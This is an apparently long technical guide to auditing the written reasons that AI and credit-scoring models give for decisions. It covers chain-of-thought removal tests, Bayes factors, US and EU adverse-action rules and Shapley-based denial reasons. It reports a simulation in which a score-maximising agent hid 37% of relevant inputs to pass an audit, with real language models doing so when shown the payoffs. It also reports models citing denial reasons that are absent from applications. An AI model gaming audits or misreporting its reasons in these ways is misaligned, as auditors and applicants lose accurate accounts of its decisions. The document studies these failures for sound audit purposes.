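One of their test tasks gives the model a sequence of elements from a 60-member mathematical group and asks for their product. The model can keep a running product in its chain. He and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for long sequences without the chain at chance, which is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Small transformers trained to write the running product gave correct answers at every length, and their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler, random text or a template replaced the chain.

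The ceiling is unknown for most real tasks. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain of reasoning lowered larger models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, so the order a reader would follow mattered little to the final answer once the chain was complete.

The theorem gives an auditor only limited evidence. It applies only where accuracy exceeds the ceiling. Many routine decisions may need no chain, because a model could compare a few numbers with a cutoff in a single pass. The theorem concerns average accuracy over a task, so it doesn't identify which answers needed their chain. It also allows the chain to be unreadable or misleading. For example, the hiring model's answer could depend entirely on a chain that never mentions gender, even though gender influenced what the model wrote in it.

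### The self-consistency objection

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects to tests of this kind. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the tests only compare some of the model's outputs with others, so they measure self-consistency and don't establish whether the same internal computation produced both the explanation and the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

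The objection is correct about what a passed test can prove. Like the two banks' rule programs, two models can behave identically while working differently inside. Examining their internal workings can in principle distinguish them, but this also needs care. Wang and colleagues identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed these shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. When the overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median fall rose only from 50% to 54%. Observing the overlap was therefore a poor substitute for an experiment, even inside the model.

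Behavioural tests can check a model's explanation because many explanations make claims about behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a behavioural claim that an experiment can test, and they expressly exclude claims about internal computation. If a model's explanation implies that gender made no difference, but swapping the genders reverses its preference, the explanation is wrong whatever the model computed internally. This is a better defence of behavioural tests than the usual one, that behaviour is what an outside auditor can observe, because the limits of an auditor's access don't change what a test proves.

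A failed test can therefore refute a claim about a model's behaviour without access to its internals, but passing doesn't prove that an account of the model's inner workings is correct. A true explanation can also fail a removal test when the input contains redundant information, so self-consistency is necessary only with respect to what the explanation claims.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that training a model to do better on one measure of faithful reasoning did not consistently improve its results on others. This is another reason to name the test in any report.

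### A protocol for written reasons

Suppose a language model rejects a nurse's application for a hospital post. Its explanation cites her lack of intensive care experience and a two-year gap in employment. The auditor can query the model and supply edited reasoning.

Before altering the input, the auditor should check that it contains each fact the explanation cites. If the explanation cites a gap in employment that the application doesn't show, there is nothing to remove and an unchanged answer would be meaningless, but the fabricated fact is itself a finding. If the explanation cites an absence, such as a lack of intensive-care experience, the auditor should confirm that the application doesn't mention any such experience.

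The original application and each altered version then need repeat runs. When rejection rates are near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 30 percentage points requires about 44 runs per version, and a shift of 15 points requires about 174. A version with only harmless rewording should be run the same number of times as a baseline.

The auditor tests the cited facts by adding the missing experience, closing the gap, and then doing both together, in case either reason alone is enough for a rejection. The model has to write new reasoning each time. If the auditor changes the application but keeps the old reasoning, the text still refers to the missing experience, and the answer may stay the same just because of that. To test for omissions, the auditor must separately edit facts that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the nurse's age and sex.

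To test the reasoning text, the auditor leaves the application unchanged. The auditor removes sentences that state the verdict, then replaces groups of related steps, including every step that repeats the same point, with filler of the same length. As a control, the auditor inserts the same filler elsewhere in the reasoning without removing anything. If the control changes the answer as often as the replacement does, the disturbance from adding filler explains the result. If the replacement changes the answer clearly more often, the answer depends on what those steps contained.

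## Turning the result into audit evidence

After running a check, an auditor still has to decide how strongly the result counts for or against the explanation. For a null result, that depends on how often the check would produce one for inputs the model uses and how often for inputs it doesn't use.

### Weighing a null result

In an invented example, an explanation names late payments as a reason for a denial, and resetting them to zero leaves the risk score unchanged. Suppose the check gives a null result 95% of the time when the score doesn't depend on the input in that decision, and 70% of the time when it does. The second figure is high because another input can often sustain the score. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

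likelihood ratio = P(null if unused) / P(null if used) = 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4

The auditor multiplies the odds that the input was unused by this ratio. Even odds become 1.4 to 1, so the probability rises only from 50% to 58%.

The auditor then clears the overdue-accounts field, which might be masking the effect of late payments, and resets late payments again. Suppose the two tests together would miss only 20% of the inputs that the model uses. If the score still doesn't respond to late payments, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and even odds become a probability of 83%. This assumes that the second test adds no false alarms. If false alarms from the second test lowered the 0.95 to 0.90, the ratio would be 4.5.

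A changed score would have been stronger evidence. The single reset changes the score for 30% of the inputs the model uses and 5% of those it doesn't, so a change would have favoured the explanation by a ratio of 6 to 1.

*The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of ratio, called a Bayes factor, for financial audits. Derks and colleagues object that a p-value can only count against a hypothesis. In their example, an auditor wants to confirm that no more than 3% of a company's purchase orders have an incorrect signature, and finds no errors in 99 orders. The p-value is 1, which means only that the sample contains no evidence against the claim. The Bayes factor is about 31 in favour of the claim.

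That figure depends on what the auditor assumes beforehand. Derks and colleagues gave the company credit for earlier risk assessments, equivalent to 33 error-free orders. If the auditor instead treated every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the same 99 orders would give a factor of about 650, because very high error rates would almost never produce an error-free sample. The ratio for a null result also depends on prior assumptions. An auditor who assumes that a used input always has a large effect will overstate the strength of a null result as evidence, so the report should state the effect size assumed in calculating the 0.20.

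Derks and colleagues reproduce a conventional scale on which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" and one between 3 and 10 is "moderate". The report should give the Bayes factor itself so that readers can apply it to their own prior odds, which may not be even. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that late payments were unused would move only to 54% after a Bayes factor of 4.75.

Repeating a weak check adds little. If the auditor ran the single reset ten times and multiplied the ratios, the odds would appear to reach 21 to 1. But if overdue accounts hid the effect in the first run, they would also hide it in the other nine.

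### Where the rates come from

The auditor estimates the first rate from inputs that have no effect, such as a field with zero weight, and the second from positive controls. If the auditor runs both tests on 20 cases in which late payments do affect the score, and four give a null result, the estimate of the second rate is 0.20. With so few controls, the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.42, so the ratio could be from 2.3 to 12.

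The controls also have to resemble the disputed case. If each control applicant had only one reason for denial, but applicants like the woman whose denial is disputed usually have several, the check would look better at detecting the inputs the model used than it is.

For the same reason, rates from one model or dataset may not carry over to another. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* had five language models rate the importance of each part of a question, then compared the ratings with the effects of altering those parts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement was 0.965 for maths word problems but 0.458 for questions that require implicit reasoning. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, found no method that did best in every setting. The auditor should therefore estimate the rates on the audited model and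 repeat the controls after retraining. A model can also respond differently to test inputs than to ordinary ones.

### A proposal to certify explanations

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, from August 2026, proposes a "Trust Score" as a step towards certifying explanations. By default, the score is the average of two measures. Robustness is high if an explanation barely changes when the tester adds random noise to the inputs. Fidelity is supposed to show whether the highlighted features matter to the model. To calculate it, the tester replaces the k highest-ranked features with their averages:

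fidelity = 1 − | f(x) − f(x without the top k) | / ( |f(x)| + ε )

Here f(x) is the model's output, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The tester averages the result over several values of k.

The paper interprets a fidelity value near 1 as a sign that removing the features noticeably shifted the prediction, and a value near 0 as a sign that the model doesn't rely on them. As printed, the formula gives the opposite. Fidelity is 0.25 if the prediction drops from 0.80 to 0.20, but 0.99 if it only drops to 0.79. Elsewhere the paper notes that fidelity approaches 1 when a very confident model's prediction barely changes, which fits the formula but not the paper's interpretation.

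The published results fit the formula too. They come from models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. The table shows the results for a neural network, alongside the average prediction shift that the formula implies.

| Features removed | Fidelity, SHAP | Implied shift | Fidelity, LIME | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.839 | 16% | 0.984 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.734 | 27% | 0.957 | 4% |
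| 82 | 0.735 | 27% | 0.734 | 27% |

Fidelity falls as the tester removes more features, whereas it should generally rise if a high value meant a large shift. The paper concludes that LIME's top three features are important to the network, but by the printed formula, removing them moved the prediction about a tenth as far as removing SHAP's top three.

Subtracting fidelity from 1 before averaging, so that a high value means a large shift in the output, reverses the ranking of LIME and SHAP. The published Trust Scores for the network are 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP, while the corrected scores are about 0.43 and 0.47. The published formula would also give a perfect 1 to a useless explanation that always highlighted the same unused feature, because the explanation would never change under noise and the feature would never affect the output. The corrected formula would still give it 0.5,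 because stability makes up half the score.

The results for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, are harder to interpret. Fidelity was about 0.620 for both explanation methods, whether the testers removed 3 features or 82. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, which would make the model barely respond to removals, but a fidelity of 0.620 implies that predictions moved by 38%. Perhaps the model relied on a few features that both methods ranked in their top three. Removing three random features would have helped test this, but the study reports no such baseline.

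Even with a correct formula, an auditor couldn't tell from one number which test an explanation failed. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps six kinds of evidence separate, including faithfulness, stability and agreement between methods, because they have different units and are used to answer different questions. Users then look at the kinds they need for their purpose. This suits an audit better because a bank that must give accurate reasons can't make up for inaccurate reasons by showing that they are stable.

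### What existing standards require

Financial auditors already follow detailed rules about evidence. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, defines audit evidence in *AS 1105*. The standard was written for financial statements, but much of it applies equally well to explanations.

| Rule for financial audits | Equivalent for an explanation-sensitivity check |
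|---|---|
| Evidence must be relevant and reliable, and more of the same kind can't make up for poor quality | Ten repeats of a weak check don't replace a joint alteration |
| A test's relevance depends on whether its design targets overstatement or understatement | Altering the highlighted inputs looks for reasons that don't belong on the list, and altering the others looks for missing ones |
| The auditor tests the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces | The auditor confirms that the record and explanation the bank supplies match what the model received and what the applicant was told |
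| Asking staff is not enough to show that a control works | A developer's assurance that the model ignores a field needs support from model runs or code |
| Results from specially selected items don't extend to the whole population | Checks on applicants who complained don't give an error rate for all applicants |
| If two sources of evidence conflict, the auditor does the work needed to resolve the conflict | If the log names a rule but resetting its input changes nothing, the auditor looks for a second rule |

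The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk is less specific. It calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get changes made. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models, but it sets no test for whether an interpretability measure is accurate.

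The guidance's definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The definition would cover the bank's scoring model but probably not its two-rule denial program, although explanations of that program's decisions can mislead applicants just as easily. Ignoring the guidance does not by itself expose a bank to supervisory criticism, but regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

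### Access, advance decisions and independence

Besides query access, the input record and the explanation, the auditor needs the exact version of the model that made the decision, its unrounded scores, and the program and settings that produced the explanation. The auditor also needs data on other applicants to choose baselines and realistic replacement values, and may need the weights, code or logs if a null result is disputed.

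Getting this access can take longer than the tests. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of two models that predict patients' risk of death, which took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months. Lack of data access was one of the most common barriers to doing such audits routinely. One model made predictions every day, but the team couldn't retrieve past ones, so it used those from a single day in each setting. An auditor who wants to examine a particular decision should ask the firm to save the inputs and output when the model makes it.

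Before seeing any results, the auditor should fix in writing the claim, the cases, the replacement values, the smallest effect that matters, the number of runs, the controls, and which results would lead to which finding. Later tests are still useful, but the report should label them as additions. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of research on models' inner workings should be able to ask whether researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They also recommend testing random or complete sets of cases and reporting the negative cases. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed.

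The audited firm should not choose the explanation method and reference value on its own, because either choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose the firm can choose among ten combinations, and each would pass a wrong explanation 10% of the time. If the results were independent, at least one combination would pass it 65% of the time, and the firm could report that one without falsifying anything.

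The firm still has to help, because its staff know which fields depend on one another and which values are realistic. The firm could propose one reference value and the auditor another before either sees a result. The explanation method is different, because the auditor must test the explanation the applicant received, even if a better method exists. But the auditor can ask which other methods the firm tried and what they showed. Similarly, the PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods of specialists a company employs, and to obtain more persuasive evidence the more the company can influence the specialists' judgment.

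*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* shows why an auditor shouldn't test only the inputs an explanation names. Suppose an input changes the answer half the time, and the explanation correctly rates its importance at 0.5. If the auditor tests it only three times, the measured effect will usually differ from 0.5 by chance, which lowers the explanation's score. An explanation that left the input out would avoid this penalty, because the auditor wouldn't test that input.

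In a simulation, an agent that maximised its score under this rule hid 37% of the inputs that mattered. With 10% of the tests reserved for inputs chosen without regard to the explanation, the agent reported truthfully about 98% of the time. Real language models also switched to hiding inputs when they saw a table of the payoffs, but much less when they had to work out the incentive themselves. The result is therefore a better guide to how a firm might design explanations to pass an audit than to how current models behave unprompted. An auditor can reserve some tests for unnamed inputs without increasing the total number of tests.

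### Wording the finding

Most checks cannot establish that "the explanation is unfaithful" or that "the model did not use late payments." The sample wording below is for an invented denial in which the bank cited late payments.

| Finding | When it applies | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The explanation made a definite claim, and a valid test gave the opposite result | "The bank told the applicant that it would have approved her if she had had no late payments. With late payments set to zero and all other fields as submitted, the model still denied the application. The bank's statement is incorrect for this application and model version." |
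| Not supported | The check could have detected an effect that matters, and found none | "Setting late payments to zero changed the risk score by less than 1 point, whether or not overdue accounts were also cleared. The same tests missed 20% of known effects in control cases. The results do not support the claim that late payments contributed to this denial, but do not prove that they played no part." |
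| Supported within stated limits | The output changed as claimed, by more than the baseline | "Changing late payments from three to zero, with all other fields as submitted, lowered the risk score by 15 points. This supports the claim that the score depended on late payments in this application. The check did not test whether the bank omitted other reasons." |
| Inconclusive | The check failed its controls, or its results fit both possibilities | "Setting late payments to zero had no measurable effect, but the same test missed 70% of known effects in control cases. The result neither supports nor contradicts the explanation." |

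In the invented example, the single reset, with a ratio of 1.4, would be inconclusive. Adding the second test would justify "not supported" if there were enough controls to make the ratio of 4.75 reliable.

Reporting an inconclusive result keeps auditors from presenting a failure of the test as a fact about the model, though they may be reluctant to report one after months of work. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026), which concerns AI audits of redundant website content, includes this option in its procedure. The system gives no verdict if the measurement fails its own checks, for example if a controlled change to a page doesn't move the result in the expected direction. Abstaining only when a model reports low confidence would miss some of these failures, since a faulty measurement can produce a confident answer.

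### What to record

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, whose amended version takes effect on December 15, 2026, requires financial auditors to keep enough information for an experienced auditor with no connection to the work to understand what they did, found and concluded. The records must also include information that contradicts the final conclusion. After the file is complete, auditors can't delete anything from it, and any addition must include a date, a name and a reason. The same standard of detail would let another auditor repeat an explanation-sensitivity check.

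| Part of the check | What the report or its files should contain |
|---|---|
| Model | Version, software version, settings, decision cutoff and type of access |
| Explanation | The text or scores as issued, the method, its settings and reference data, and any random seed |
| Case | The input record as the model received it, and how the auditor selected it |
| Claim | The exact claim, the smallest effect that matters and the date the auditor fixed them |
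| Alterations | Every original and replacement value in ordinary units, the fields changed together and who chose the values |
| Runs | The number and dates of the runs, and every unrounded output, including those from failed or discarded runs |
| Comparisons | The random baselines, repeat runs and controls, with their individual results |
| Analysis | The formula, the intervals, any correction for multiple tests and the assumptions behind a likelihood ratio |
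| Conclusion | The finding, any contrary results, changes to the original plan, and who did and reviewed the work |

Saving the individual outputs matters most when the auditor uses a hosted model, because the provider may update or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the check. A second auditor can then at least redo the analysis from the saved outputs.

A check can be fully documented and still be invalid. If the first auditor used an impossible reference value, a second auditor who follows the records exactly will get the same misleading result. The second auditor should therefore repeat the original check to confirm the result, then run it again with an independently chosen reference value.

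## Auditing credit decisions

When a US lender denies someone credit, it must tell the applicant the main reasons or explain how to ask for them, so an auditor usually has a written explanation to test. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and a federal rule, Regulation B, sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes: having to give reasons makes lenders less likely to discriminate, and learning the reasons lets applicants correct an error or improve their finances before they apply again. An accurate notice may still not help applicants in these ways.

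### What a US notice must contain

The reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be specific and include the principal ones. Under the rule quoted in the BankersOnline thread *reg b adverse action*, a lender can't just tell an applicant that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, adds in its official comments, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the denial, the lender may list only factors that the system scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the actual factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see its relevance. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

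Regulation B also includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. Under its Appendix C, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender doesn't meet its duty by ticking a reason it did not use.

An auditor can use an explanation-sensitivity check to test both halves of the accuracy rule by altering the unlisted factors as well as the listed ones. But a lender doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so listing "length of residence" is enough. Listing it doesn't imply that a longer residence would have led to approval, so the notice can still be accurate if the denial stands after the auditor changes the length of residence.

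The CFPB also gives lenders some choice in how they select the reasons. They may pick the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. They may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of either comparison.

The two methods can disagree even in the simplest model. In the bank's first formula, the woman with 80% credit use, three late payments and an income of $50,000 scored 68 points. Suppose applicants who barely passed average 65% credit use, 0.6 late payments and $58,000, which gives them a score of 44.5.

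| Factor | Extra points compared with all applicants | Extra points compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 25 | 7.5 |
| Late payments | 15 | 14.4 |
| Income | 2 | 1.6 |

The leading reason for the applicant's credit decision is credit use under one method and late payments under the other. If an auditor ranks the reasons differently from the lender, the auditor can't conclude that the lender made an error without knowing which comparison the lender used.

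If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the applicant up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. The CFPB does not accept these factors in place of the lender's own reasons for its decision. When the score came from a credit bureau, the key factors and the lender's reasons describe different models, so the auditor has to test them separately.

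### The withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It issued another on adverse action notices in 2023, then withdrew both in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the accuracy requirement is in the statute and the official comments, which the withdrawal did not affect.

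The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself in April 2026. The final rule removed the "effects test" and states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, or liability for a neutral practice that harms one group more than another (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes designed for particular groups. The changes took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

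Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic). An auditor who finds that a model denies one group more often may now have a weaker case under Regulation B, but giving an inaccurate reason for a denial breaches the same duty as it did in 2022.

### Explanations under EU law

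The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A credit agency can therefore be subject to the rules even when the lender makes the final decision.

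In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute between an Austrian consumer and the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused the consumer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the consumer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency might meet the requirement by describing how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

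An explanation of that kind is a stronger claim than a US notice, because an auditor can refute it by showing that the different data produce the same result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision made using a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers credit scoring. Those duties include record-keeping that auditors would rely on, so for now the two court rulings are a firmer basis for an audit.

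### How the Wells Fargo procedure selects reasons

Neither US nor EU rules specify how to calculate the reasons for a credit decision from a complex model. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method developed at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The lender compares the denied applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, then divides the difference in their log-odds of default among the factors. The lender gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for the denial.

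For two factors that interact, the share of the first is

share of factor 1 = ½ [ f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂) + f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂) ]

Here f is the log-odds, and D and A mark the values of the denied applicant and the approved reference. The formula averages two effects of factor 1, one with factor 2 at the applicant's value and one with it at the reference's. With more factors, the same averaging gives Shapley values. Exact calculation takes 2ᴷ model runs for K factors, or about a million for 20, which Nair and colleagues consider practical.

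One demonstration of the method used a neural network with ten inputs, trained on data for 50,000 simulated credit card customers. The network was constrained so that six of the inputs, such as the number of overdue accounts, could push predicted risk in only one direction. These constraints also help an auditor, because if predicted risk rose after a customer cleared an overdue account, there would have to be a fault in the test or the model.

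The lender in the demonstration denies anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. The reference profile has a probability of 1.6%. The table shows two denied applicants and their distances from the cutoff, calculated from the published figures.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default probability | 29.4% | 85.8% |
| Log-odds above the reference | 3.24 | 5.91 |
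| Log-odds above the cutoff | 0.22 | 2.90 |
| Share of credit age | 1.93 (59%) | 1.79 (30%) |
| Share of credit inquiries | 1.17 (36%) | 0 |
| Share of overdue accounts | 0 | 4.48 (76%) |

A notice for either applicant would list two reasons. For the first applicant, resetting either factor to its reference value would probably reverse the denial, since both shares far exceed 0.22. For the second applicant, resetting the overdue accounts would probably reverse it, but resetting credit age probably wouldn't. The procedure doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures the distance to the reference without considering the cutoff.

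The procedure also permits a reference close to the cutoff, which Shanklin and colleagues prefer. They reason that a notice has to explain why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, and that the first method in the CFPB's comments also compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The lender does not require applicants to be excellent, yet most of the first applicant's 3.24 points are the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

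Grouping related inputs also changes the reasons a notice gives. Before Nair and colleagues grouped them, the second applicant's four largest shares belonged to accounts 30 days overdue, the total amount overdue, credit age and accounts 60 days overdue, so a notice with four reasons would have cited overdue debt three times.

### Two accurate reasons that don't reverse the denial

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which the method leaves out the factors that matter most. A short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A record of missed payments adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

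| Factor | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| High credit use | 4 | 2 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The shares add up to the full difference of 9.5. A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would lower the log-odds by more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give no reason to check that record.

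Suppose this applicant is 6 above the cutoff. Correcting any one factor leaves the denial in place, so the auditor tries pairs.

| Factors corrected | Fall in log-odds | Position relative to the cutoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries (both listed) | 5.5 | 0.5 above | Denied |
| Credit use and delinquency | 7 | 1 below | Approved |
| Credit use and inquiries | 6.5 | 0.5 below | Approved |
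| Credit use and credit history | 4 | 2 above | Denied |

Replacing credit use with credit history in either of the two successful pairs also reverses the denial, so four of the six possible pairs reverse it. The notice lists one of the two pairs that do not reverse it.

The two factors listed in the notice raised the predicted risk by 3 and 2.5 in log-odds. The model did depend on both, so the auditor can conclude that the listed reasons are genuine, but that correcting them would not have been enough for approval. An auditor who looked only at the decision would see no change after correcting both factors and might wrongly conclude that the notice was false.

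Whether the notice omitted a principal reason is harder to settle. Credit use ties for first if "principal" means having the largest effect when corrected alone, but ties for last if it means having the largest Shapley share. Shanklin and colleagues find support for both readings. The first serves the applicant better by drawing attention to the most consequential problem, while the second avoids counting a joint effect twice. The CFPB's comments don't settle this, because they describe factors that each have their own score, as in a traditional scorecard, and two factors that matter only together don't have separate scores.

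Ranking factors by their individual effects can also fail. If the 4-point penalty followed an OR rule, a lender using this ranking would leave out both credit history and credit use.

The lender in this example could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, which the CFPB's comments allow. It could also treat credit history and credit use as one factor. Their combined share would be 4, so a two-reason notice would list the combined factor and delinquency.

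If a lender defends the original notice with a faithfulness score, the auditor should check what the score measures. Shanklin and colleagues showed that the Wells Fargo ranking is equivalent to a version of faithfulness correlation, one of the eight criteria they compared. The notice this procedure selects always scores highest on that version among notices of the same length, so a high score would only confirm that the lender had followed its own procedure.

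### Tests of explanation tools

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess on a 2023 study of tools that give reasons for a credit model's denials. They tested open-source methods and tools from seven companies on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified factors behind the denials, even for complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose. An auditor can't infer from these results whether a particular lender's tool works on its current model.

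*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) later looked more closely at the comparison a tool makes. Sudjianto had also co-written the Wells Fargo procedure. The two researchers used simulated credit records, so they knew every applicant's true risk. They trained models made of many decision trees, then explained 400 denials in each of five simulations by comparing each denied applicant with 50 who had only just passed.

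Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason in about 7% of cases. Choosing the 50 comparison applicants the model treated as most similar to the denied applicant, instead of choosing 50 at random, changed it in 32% of cases. All the comparison applicants came from just below the risk cutoff, so a lender could still affect the leading reason under a rule that requires comparison with applicants who only just passed.

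In the most extreme case, the denied applicant used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit and had one seriously overdue account.

| | Random applicants who just passed | Most similar applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of credit cards and similar credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
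| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The leading reason is delinquency in the first comparison and the applicant's credit card use in the second. An auditor who reset the applicant's credit card use to the first group's average would find no effect, because both values are 53%.

Sudjianto and Burakov don't say which comparison is right. The random selection is closer to the CFPB's first method, which takes the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A lender that prefers similar applicants would have to argue that its results are "substantially similar", which is difficult if the leading reason often changes. But the 32% comes from simulated records, so the rate could differ for a real lender.

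The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the length of their credit history counted against them by 0.40 in the first comparison. The simulation was designed to treat newer credit files as less risky for people with high credit use. If a real model behaved this way and the factor was a principal reason for the decision, the lender would have to disclose it, even if it looked strange to the applicant.

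### Reasons written by language models

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes a system in which a language model writes up the calculated factors, and gives an example of how this step can go wrong. A 34-year-old renter earning $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model predicted a 94% chance of default. The language model's explanation listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans as reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, age, income and the venture purpose had each lowered the predicted risk. The largest factor by far was the size of the loan, which the explanation omitted.

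This is one case, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* gives no failure rate. The language model, phi-2, has only 2.7 billion parameters and is far weaker than current ones. A higher income would make the loan smaller relative to income, which might lower the predicted risk, so the complaint about income could be correct in that sense. The audit did not test this because it did not rerun the scoring model.

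The underlying attributions were not very stable either. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors but often ranked them differently. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants examined and lowered it for the rest, so a language model can't infer the direction of the effect from general knowledge about lending.

The scoring model also relied heavily on a "loan grade" that reflected earlier defaults. The separate field for earlier defaults ranked 16th of 17 in importance. A notice based on the attributions could therefore omit earlier defaults even though they had affected the decision through the grade. Listing "loan grade" would tell the applicant little, and it comes close to citing the lender's internal standards, which Regulation B does not accept. The auditor should find out what went into the composite field and run the check on those inputs as well.

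### Mortgage denial reasons

When a language model both makes a decision and explains it, changing an input can alter the decision without altering the explanation, or the reverse. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested this with real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied in 2023. They made two versions of each application. One kept the original neighbourhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents were a majority or a large minority. The other used data from a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio were the same in both.

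They gave 8,373 such pairs to four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government. With four versions of the instructions, this came to 267,936 runs.

Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most combinations of state and group. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

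The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons, so an auditor who recorded only decisions would have found almost no difference between them. Among the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods that it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the altered version. It chose "Other" in 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the altered ones.

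Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history in 52.6% of double denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, and in 45.9% when the same applications had a White neighbourhood's data. The applications contained no credit history. If a lender copied this reason into a notice, the notice would not accurately describe a factor the model had used. The models also cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, but this difference is less clear-cut because a property's location can affect its value.

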